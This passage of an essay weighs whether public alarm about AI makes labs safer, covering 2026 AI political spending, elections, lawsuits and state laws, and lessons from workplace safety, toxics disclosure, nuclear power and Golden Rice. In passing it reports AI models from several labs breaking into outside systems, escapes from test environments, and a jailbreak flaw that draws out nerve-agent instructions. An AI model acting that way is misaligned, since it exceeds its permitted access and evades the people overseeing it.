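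The AI industry's political ads suggest it knew how unpopular AI had become. One of the first ads from the super PAC Leading the Future, for a Texas Republican, praised "promoting American technology investment" and never mentioned AI, as Gold reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025). By late October, the two biggest AI political networks had put $50.7 million into primaries but only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept relayed by HR NEWS in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

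The Intercept thought the networks had retreated once they saw how voters felt. Leading the Future considered its money more effective in primaries, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Its experience in South Carolina fits both explanations. Two allied committees spent $4.8 million there to help Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state Donald Trump had carried by 18 points.

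### What the midterms changed

Democrats won the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that more than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But voters can say AI mattered without having voted differently because of it, and HR NEWS noted before the election that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning*, describe candidates who campaigned hard against the industry and won, but also a strong national swing towards Democrats.

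Much of the public anger was about data centres, which 43 cities voted to restrict. A politician who won by promising lower electricity bills has no particular mandate to test AI models for dangerous abilities, and could satisfy voters by making the labs pay more for power.

Elections also don't lead directly to laws. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed a frontier AI law much like California's. It cleared a House committee without dissent, but the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died. In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator of his own party by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He plans to reintroduce the bill.

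In Congress, too, opponents can block a bill with far fewer votes than supporters need to pass one. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. The same obstacles can also stop the industry. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then set up a task force by executive order to challenge state laws in court.

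### Why companies both improve and fight

Both sides of the argument about fear can use this record. A company that expects a strict rule can improve its practices to prepare for it, or try to defeat it. Suppose a rule would cost a company $300 million and has a 60% chance of passing. A $50 million campaign that cut the chance to 40% would save the company $60 million on average, $10 million more than the campaign cost. If angry voters made the same campaign half as effective, it would save only $30 million, and the company would do better to accept the rule.

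Public worry therefore makes rules more likely, which gives companies more to oppose, but it also makes their opposition less likely to succeed. A company may also support and resist regulation at the same time. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law while its president helped fund a network opposed to state regulation. Anthropic supported the same law and funded candidates who wanted stricter rules, but its draft federal bill would have overridden many of the states' powers.

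Critics of AI alarm can fairly say that some of this money was wasted. If a safety researcher costs $500,000 a year, Leading the Future's $54 million would have paid for 108 of them for a year. But much of the money came from investors, who probably wouldn't have spent it on safety research otherwise. Anthropic's donations are a more direct tradeoff, since the company could have spent that money on its own testing.

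### Two lawsuits and a hoax

Alarm has also put the labs at risk of being sued, both for slowing down and for failing to stop. On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They alleged that the companies had broken antitrust law by agreeing to slow AI development, and that the slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. Amodei had proposed a slowdown on September 12, and the heads of the other three labs endorsed it the same day, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

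The subscribers don't deny the danger. Their lead lawyer said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies controlled its safety. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* (2026) reports that they accept that development should slow, but call Amodei's plan a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own accountability. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also don't object to companies asking the government for rules. Publicly endorsing a slowdown isn't obviously the same as agreeing to carry one out, so the case may depend on what the companies promised each other privately.

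In November Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings. This is another way candour can hurt a company, because a lab that had never admitted any danger would have given them less to cite.

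The two suits conflict less than they seem to, because the labs would need no private agreement if a court or legislature ordered them all to slow down. Until then, a lab that slows down alone may lose its lead, and the antitrust suit makes it riskier for labs to slow down together. Yet the race models suggest that restraint lasts only when each lab expects the others to follow.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations. Altman replied that the labs didn't need to wait for one. President Trump dismissed the fear behind the request, saying that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax. Widespread public concern doesn't necessarily lead to strict policy. Most Americans wanted more safety rules, but his White House spent the year trying to stop states from writing them.

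### Too strict or too weak?

A rule is disproportionate if it costs more than the harm it is expected to prevent. Suppose ten developers each spend $20 million a year complying with a law meant to prevent a $100 billion disaster. The law is worth its $200 million annual cost if it lowers the yearly chance of the disaster by at least 0.2 percentage points. For a $1 trillion disaster, 0.02 points would be enough.

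Nobody can measure changes that small, but the calculation shows why an inexpensive rule against a very large harm is worthwhile even if its effect is slight. The frontier laws seem to pass that test easily, because they apply to a few rich companies and much of what they require is paperwork that the labs had already begun to produce.

The state laws look more vulnerable to the charge that they are too weak. The largest Illinois fine, $3 million, is 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest developer that faces the heaviest duties, and a far smaller share for the biggest labs. A company that expected to earn $50 million by releasing a model a month early could pay the fine and still profit from the early release. The first audits will come 18 months after the governor signed the law, and they will largely check whether a company followed a framework it wrote itself. The laws do have a wide reach,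 since legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US market for AI.

The case that policy has gone too far is stronger for the many state laws on everyday uses of AI. States considered 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). As an example of the trouble this can cause, CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, cited some online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do it (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Conflicting duties like these cost money without making anyone safer, and they hurt small firms most.

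The CCIA's estimate of the total cost is much less convincing. The CCIA says overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption, based on its own assumptions. Fiefia defends varied state laws as a way to find out what works, and he thinks even a three-year freeze would be too long because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

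Lori Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would set a federal minimum for transparency, audits and incident reporting. This could make the frontier rules stronger without removing the conflicts between other state laws. She has not yet published the full text, and the bill's effect will depend largely on who decides which state laws are strict enough to remain in force.

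## Evidence from other industries

Older industries have thousands of workplaces and decades of records, so researchers can sometimes compare firms that publicity reached with similar firms that it missed. There are too few frontier AI labs to make the same comparison.

### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The best of these studies concerns workplace safety in the United States. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) fines employers that break its safety rules, but in 2016 it and its state counterparts inspected less than 1% of the 8 million workplaces they oversee. In May 2009 OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff ($40,000 in most regions, $45,000 in the others). The releases went to local newspapers and trade publications and described what the inspectors had found. One from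 that spring, about a poultry plant in Georgia, listed missing guardrails and the use of flexible cords in place of fixed wiring.

Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff as a natural experiment. A factory with $41,000 in penalties is probably about as dangerous as one with $39,000, but only the factory above the cutoff got a press release. Companies couldn't aim to stay just below the cutoff because OSHA hadn't made it public. Johnson looked at what inspectors later found at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres of each factory.

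Workplaces near a publicised offender had 73% fewer violations than those near an offender just below the cutoff for publicity. They also had fewer serious accidents, so the improvement wasn't only in their paperwork. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to have the same effect as one press release. An earlier draft, *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017), estimated 40, so the exact figure is uncertain, but even 40 inspections cost far more than a press release.

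This is strong evidence of deterrence. The neighbouring firms changed their conduct without appearing in any news story, and such changes are very hard to detect from case histories of AI companies.

The improvement occurred only where unions were strong. The likely explanation in *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) is that bad publicity helps workers demand safer conditions and unions help them negotiate. If managers' fear of inspectors had caused the improvement, firms in areas with weak unions should have improved too. Frontier AI researchers get their bargaining power from being scarce rather than from unions, but the finding supports the idea that publicity works best when a company's own staff can use it.

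The press releases also had legal backing, because a government inspector had already found a breach of a written rule and proposed a fine. Johnson's results therefore show that publicity can make enforcement much more powerful, but they provide little evidence about whether it can replace enforcement.

### When companies report on themselves

The US Toxics Release Inventory relied mainly on publicity. In 1986, after the chemical disaster in Bhopal, India, Congress required factories to report each year how much of certain toxic chemicals they released. The law didn't require them to release any less, but reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994, and many people concluded that disclosure had shamed companies into cleaning up.

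Later research suggests that part of the fall wasn't real. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared factories' reports with readings from government air monitors and found that the air didn't always get cleaner when factories reported large drops. It also examined the first digits of the reported numbers. In many kinds of data, about 30% of numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. The figures for lead and nitric acid didn't follow this pattern, which suggests that factories were not reporting accurate estimates of those two heavily regulated chemicals.

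Reporting thresholds can also make pollution appear to fall more than it did. Suppose a factory must report its releases of a chemical if it uses more than 10,000 pounds a year. If it cuts its use from 10,500 pounds to 9,900, its reported releases drop to zero, although its actual releases may have fallen by only 6%. *What do we really know?* (Bennear, 2008) studied this problem using data from Massachusetts. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (Stavins and Miller, 2004), a progress report on the same line of research, attributed up to 40% of the state's reported decline to such thresholds.

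Some of the decline was real, but disclosure may not have caused most of it. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui, 2005) studied oil refineries, which became substantially cleaner. Much of the improvement seemed to be a by-product of ordinary rules on other pollutants, since equipment that captures one pollutant often captures several. Refineries were also cleaner in states that had set their own targets for toxic releases. Bui thinks disclosure worked mainly by giving state and local governments information they could use to write stricter rules.

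Bui also challenged earlier studies in which share prices fell when companies reported large releases. Every company's figures came out on the same day, so anything else that moved the market that day could have affected all their share prices. After correcting for this, Bui found no significant fall in oil companies' share prices. Researchers who study how AI companies' share prices respond to a scandal will face the same problem, because bad news about one lab often comes out on the same day as news about the whole industry.

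*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a critical review in the California Law Review, argues that the reported falls were largely "paper changes", with some factories passing their waste to other firms, and that disclosure works best when it has legal consequences. The review may be too pessimistic in concluding that the inventory didn't change companies' behaviour, since Bui found some evidence that it did. The review also describes how some companies added up their releases for the first time and could then manage them, a benefit that didn't depend on shame.

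Even an accurate total can direct attention to the wrong thing. The inventory counted pounds of chemicals but did not measure how poisonous each one was. Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp, in *Information Disclosure Policy*, found that when states published the data for their own factories, releases fell in weight but the risk to people's health hardly changed. An AI company could similarly improve its score by fixing many minor faults while leaving a dangerous one in place.

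Self-reported figures can also make a company look worse than it is. ProPublica, the newsroom whose name some AI practitioners used to frighten their managers, once sent a reporter to investigate an apparent hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland, but the data turned out to be wrong.

### What happened to the plants that didn't have to disclose

A later programme for greenhouse gases is a better test because researchers could compare power plants that had to disclose their emissions with plants that didn't. From 2010, US plants emitting more than 25,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year had to report their emissions in a standard, easily accessible form. Plants below that threshold were exempt, but the government already had data on them. Yang, Muller and Liang compared the two groups from 2004 to 2018 in *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (NBER, 2021).

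The large plants that had to disclose cut their emission rates by 7%, and those owned by the largest listed companies cut them by 11%. But some companies also owned small plants that were exempt, and they appear to have moved production there. Emission rates at those small plants rose by between 25% and 56%. Disclosure still helped, because this increase only partly cancelled the reduction at the large plants.

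Tomar (2023) found a similar fall of 7.9% among thousands of industrial facilities in the same programme. The evidence suggested that managers used other facilities' figures to judge their own performance. Even without public anger, a manager who learns that a rival makes the same product with a fifth less pollution knows that such a reduction is possible.

The exempt plants are another reason for disclosure rules to cover a lab's internal models as well as its released ones, so they matter more for AI than the average reduction does.

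### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Fear of nuclear power led Germany to a much costlier decision. After the accident at Fukushima in Japan on March 11, 2011, an estimated 250,000 people protested across Germany. The government took eight of the country's 17 reactors offline almost immediately, and by May it had decided to close all of them by 2022. Nothing had changed at the German reactors, which made it easier to separate the effect of the closures from other causes.

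There was no second Germany to serve as a comparison, so Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, built one statistically:

1. They collected hourly data on power plants, electricity demand, fuel prices and weather.
2. They trained a computer model to predict how much electricity each plant would generate under given conditions.
3. They ran the model with the closed reactors and without them.
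4. They converted the difference into pollution, and the pollution into deaths.

Nuclear output was 53 terawatt-hours a year (38%) lower than it would have been without the closures. Hard coal replaced more than half of the lost output, and imports and gas replaced much of the rest. Wind and solar power were growing fast, but that growth could have replaced coal if the nuclear plants had stayed open. This early version of the study estimated that the extra air pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year and put the total cost at $12 billion a year.

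The published version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis et al., 2022), lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. Deaths accounted for most of the cost in both versions, so the estimate of 1,100 deaths may also be too high. Even so, the study concludes that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile. For instance, if a serious accident cost €500 billion, closing the reactors would have to prevent one every century to justify a cost of €5 billion a year.

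Supporters of a technology can exaggerate too. The campaign group WePlanet, which opposes the nuclear phase-out, estimated its total toll at more than 24,000 premature deaths and called this about six times the most pessimistic estimate for the Chernobyl disaster. The comparison is wrong because it implies that the highest estimate for Chernobyl is about 4,000 deaths, when some published estimates run to tens of thousands.

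Germany's nuclear phase-out stayed popular, and 81% of Germans supported it in a 2015 survey. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) suggests that people could easily picture a nuclear accident, whereas nobody could trace a particular death from air pollution to a particular coal plant. The harm caused by the public's fear was therefore much harder to see than the danger of a nuclear accident.

The pressure also gave operators no reason to make their reactors safer, because the policy closed the older reactors first and eventually applied to all of them. Meanwhile, yearly operating profits at hard coal plants rose by 64%. The pressure didn't distinguish between careful and careless operators, which was the condition for it to reward safety in the market models.

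### Golden Rice

Opposition can also do harm by delaying new products. Golden Rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many young children in poor countries. Scientists announced the first version in 2000, but no country approved it for farming until the Philippines did in 2021, and a Philippine court revoked that approval in 2024.

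In *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over the previous decade because of the delay in approving Golden Rice. They assumed the rice had been available since the early 2000s. They calculated that, for waiting to be justified, the Indian government must have put the cost of approval at roughly $200 million a year or more. They treated that figure as a measure of the opposition's power.

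This estimate's weakness is that it assumes the rice was ready. Stone and Glover, two scholars of agriculture and development, argued in *Disembedding Grain* (2017) that it wasn't. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and a much richer version followed only in 2005. Breeders then had to transfer the trait into varieties that farmers grew, and some of the new plants yielded poorly in trials.

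Opponents obstructed Golden Rice. Protesters destroyed a field trial in the Philippines in 2013, and the 2024 court ruling followed a petition from farmers and campaigners, including Greenpeace. Public fear also helped produce strict rules for genetically modified crops, which slowed the work. But if breeding problems caused half of the delay, opponents caused at most the other half. No study has a comparison group that could establish how much of the delay opponents caused, because no country developed Golden Rice without opposition.

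The case still shows how fear can do harm when critics object to a whole category of product. The developers could run another safety trial, but no trial could satisfy someone who opposed all genetically modified food.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

American nuclear power is a mixed case. On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the confused operators cut off cooling water. Little radiation escaped, but the accident frightened the public. It also exposed a failure to share information. A similar valve had stuck at an Ohio plant in 1977, and the operators there had recovered, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the crew in Pennsylvania.

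By the end of 1979, the companies that ran America's reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its inspectors, many on loan from other plants, regularly visited each plant, graded it and circulated lessons from accidents and near misses. INPO kept the grades from the public but showed them to all the companies' chief executives together, so those with badly run plants had to face their peers. The industry's insurer also took the grades into account.

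Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), explains why competing nuclear companies cooperated on safety. After Three Mile Island, they believed that another serious accident anywhere might lead the public to demand the closure of every reactor. Each company's survival therefore depended on how well the others ran their plants.

This incentive can be strong. Suppose 50 companies each own a plant worth $4 billion, and any serious accident would close them all. One careless company has a 1% chance of an accident each year. If inspectors could halve that chance, each of the other 49 companies would avoid an expected loss of $20 million a year, or $980 million in total. They would gain by paying for the inspectors even though they didn't own the plant. Each would gain even more if only the others paid, so it mattered that every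 company with a reactor joined.

Blaming all the companies alike helped here, although it usually weakens the incentive to be careful. It gave the companies a reason to identify the bad plants themselves, using inspectors who could tell them from the good ones.

INPO's peer pressure also needed a regulator's backing. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant's managers did not fix the problems. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left.

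American reactors became much more reliable over the next two decades. Emergency shutdowns became rarer, and output rose from less than 60% of the plants' maximum around 1980 to about 90% in the early 2000s. INPO probably deserves some credit, but over the same period the regulator tightened its rules and the companies gained experience. Every plant belonged to INPO, so there were no non-members to compare them with.

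Building new reactors became much harder after the Three Mile Island accident. Regulators required changes to half-built plants, and each delay increased interest costs. No American company finished a reactor ordered after the accident until 2023. But the accident worsened a decline that had already begun. Costs had been rising since well before 1979, and companies had begun cancelling orders in the mid-1970s because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. If coal replaced the lost nuclear power, as it did in Germany, public fear increased air pollution even as it made existing plants safer.

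### Do AI companies depend on one another in the same way?

AI companies share part of this position, as Anthropic acknowledged when it warned investors about a backlash against the whole industry.

So far, though, AI labs haven't been punished together for one company's failure. In 2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all broke into outside systems, but none of these incidents led the government to shut down the other labs. When the Trump administration forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models in June, its rivals could keep operating and take its customers. A lab that expects to profit from a competitor's failure has much less reason to help prevent it.

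Nuclear companies also had less to lose by helping one another than frontier labs do. Most had a regional monopoly, so a company in Ohio could teach one in Pennsylvania to run a reactor better without losing customers. Frontier labs sell similar products to the same people. An inspector on loan from OpenAI who spent two weeks inside Anthropic might learn how to make models more capable as well as safer.

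An AI version of INPO would therefore need inspectors who don't work for a rival, protection from antitrust suits, and a government able to act when a lab ignored the inspectors. Public fear might help create such a body, as it did in 1979, if the labs came to believe that one disaster would close them all.

### What separates the helpful cases from the harmful ones

Publicity did the most good when critics named a specific fault, somebody could measure it against a standard, the company had the power to fix it, and fixing it left people with something safer. Three Mile Island appears twice in the table because the accident affected existing and new reactors differently.

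| Case | Specific fault? | Measurable standard? | Could the company fix it? | Safer alternative? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace press releases | Yes | Yes, with outside inspectors | Yes | Yes, the same work done more safely | Fewer violations and accidents |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Partly; weight, not danger | Yes, but companies measured themselves | Yes | Sometimes; some waste only moved | Smaller gains than reported |
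| Carbon disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, except where production moved to exempt plants | Moderate gains |
| Existing US reactors after 1979 | Yes | Yes, INPO's grades | Yes | Yes, better-run reactors | More reliable plants |
| New US reactors after 1979 | Partly | It kept changing | Only at great expense | Often not | Higher costs, almost no construction |
| German phase-out | No | No | No | Not in the short run; mostly coal | More deaths from air pollution |
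| Golden Rice | Mostly not | Partly | Not to opponents' satisfaction | Only in part; vitamin supplements miss many children | Some of a long delay |

Seven rows are too few to prove the pattern, and anyone who already knows the results can find features that fit them. But the gender-guessing programs in the face-analysis audits also had all four features, and their makers improved them within months.

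The four features also help to distinguish between demands on AI companies. "Fix the flaw that lets people get this model to explain how to make a nerve agent, and let outside testers try again" has all four. "Stop building dangerous AI" has none of them unless somebody specifies which systems are dangerous and how a company could show that its own are not.

A demand to delay the next model is harder to classify. Germany closed reactors that people were relying on, so something had to replace their electricity at once. A lab that postpones a new model can leave the old one running. The loss is then more like that from Golden Rice, since patients may wait longer for a medicine that the new model would have helped to discover. But if only a careful lab slows down, a careless rival could gain, as coal did when Germany closed its reactors.

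### Where the comparison with AI fails

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that AI has enough in common with older industries that safety experts don't have to start from scratch. They say that before disasters such as the *Challenger* space shuttle explosion, people inside the organisations usually knew about the danger, but rushed schedules, bad incentives and poor communication kept anyone from acting. If that is also true of AI labs, publicity about a known fault could help a worried engineer, as it helped unionised workers.

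Boeing argued to regulators that a new system on its 737 MAX-8 was safe because the system had worked on a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways, and fatal crashes followed. Similarly, a method of applying pressure that worked on factories could fail at AI labs if labs differ from factories in ways that matter.

The most important difference from AI is that factories have thousands of violations and injuries every year, so inspectors can count them and researchers can see whether they fall. AI catastrophes can't be tracked this way because they haven't happened. If the yearly risk of one were 1%, there would be about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. If the risk were 0.1%, the chance would be about 99%. Ten safe years could therefore hardly distinguish a risk from one ten times smaller. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem and counted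 emergency shutdowns and near misses instead. AI auditors could count escapes from test environments, but they don't yet know how well such incidents predict a disaster.

Kroll and colleagues don't solve this problem, because they set aside hypothetical future systems and consider risks from systems that people already use. Their argument is much stronger for a hospital's diagnostic program than for an AI that surpasses all human experts.

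The case against fear is also weaker when the harm is unprecedented. Jarvis and colleagues could call Germany's decision a mistake because researchers had estimated the likelihood and cost of a reactor accident. No comparable estimates exist for a loss of control over AI. If the harm could include human extinction, we can't tell from the German figures whether a precaution as expensive as Germany's would be worth the money.

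AI also changes faster than any of these industries did. The carbon study followed plants for eight years after disclosure began, and INPO took most of a decade to show clear results. A factory guardrail installed this year will still be useful in ten years, but a lab may replace a model within months of fixing it. Pressure on a lab therefore has to change how it tests and releases every model, because by the time the public learns of a fault in one, the lab may already be training the next.
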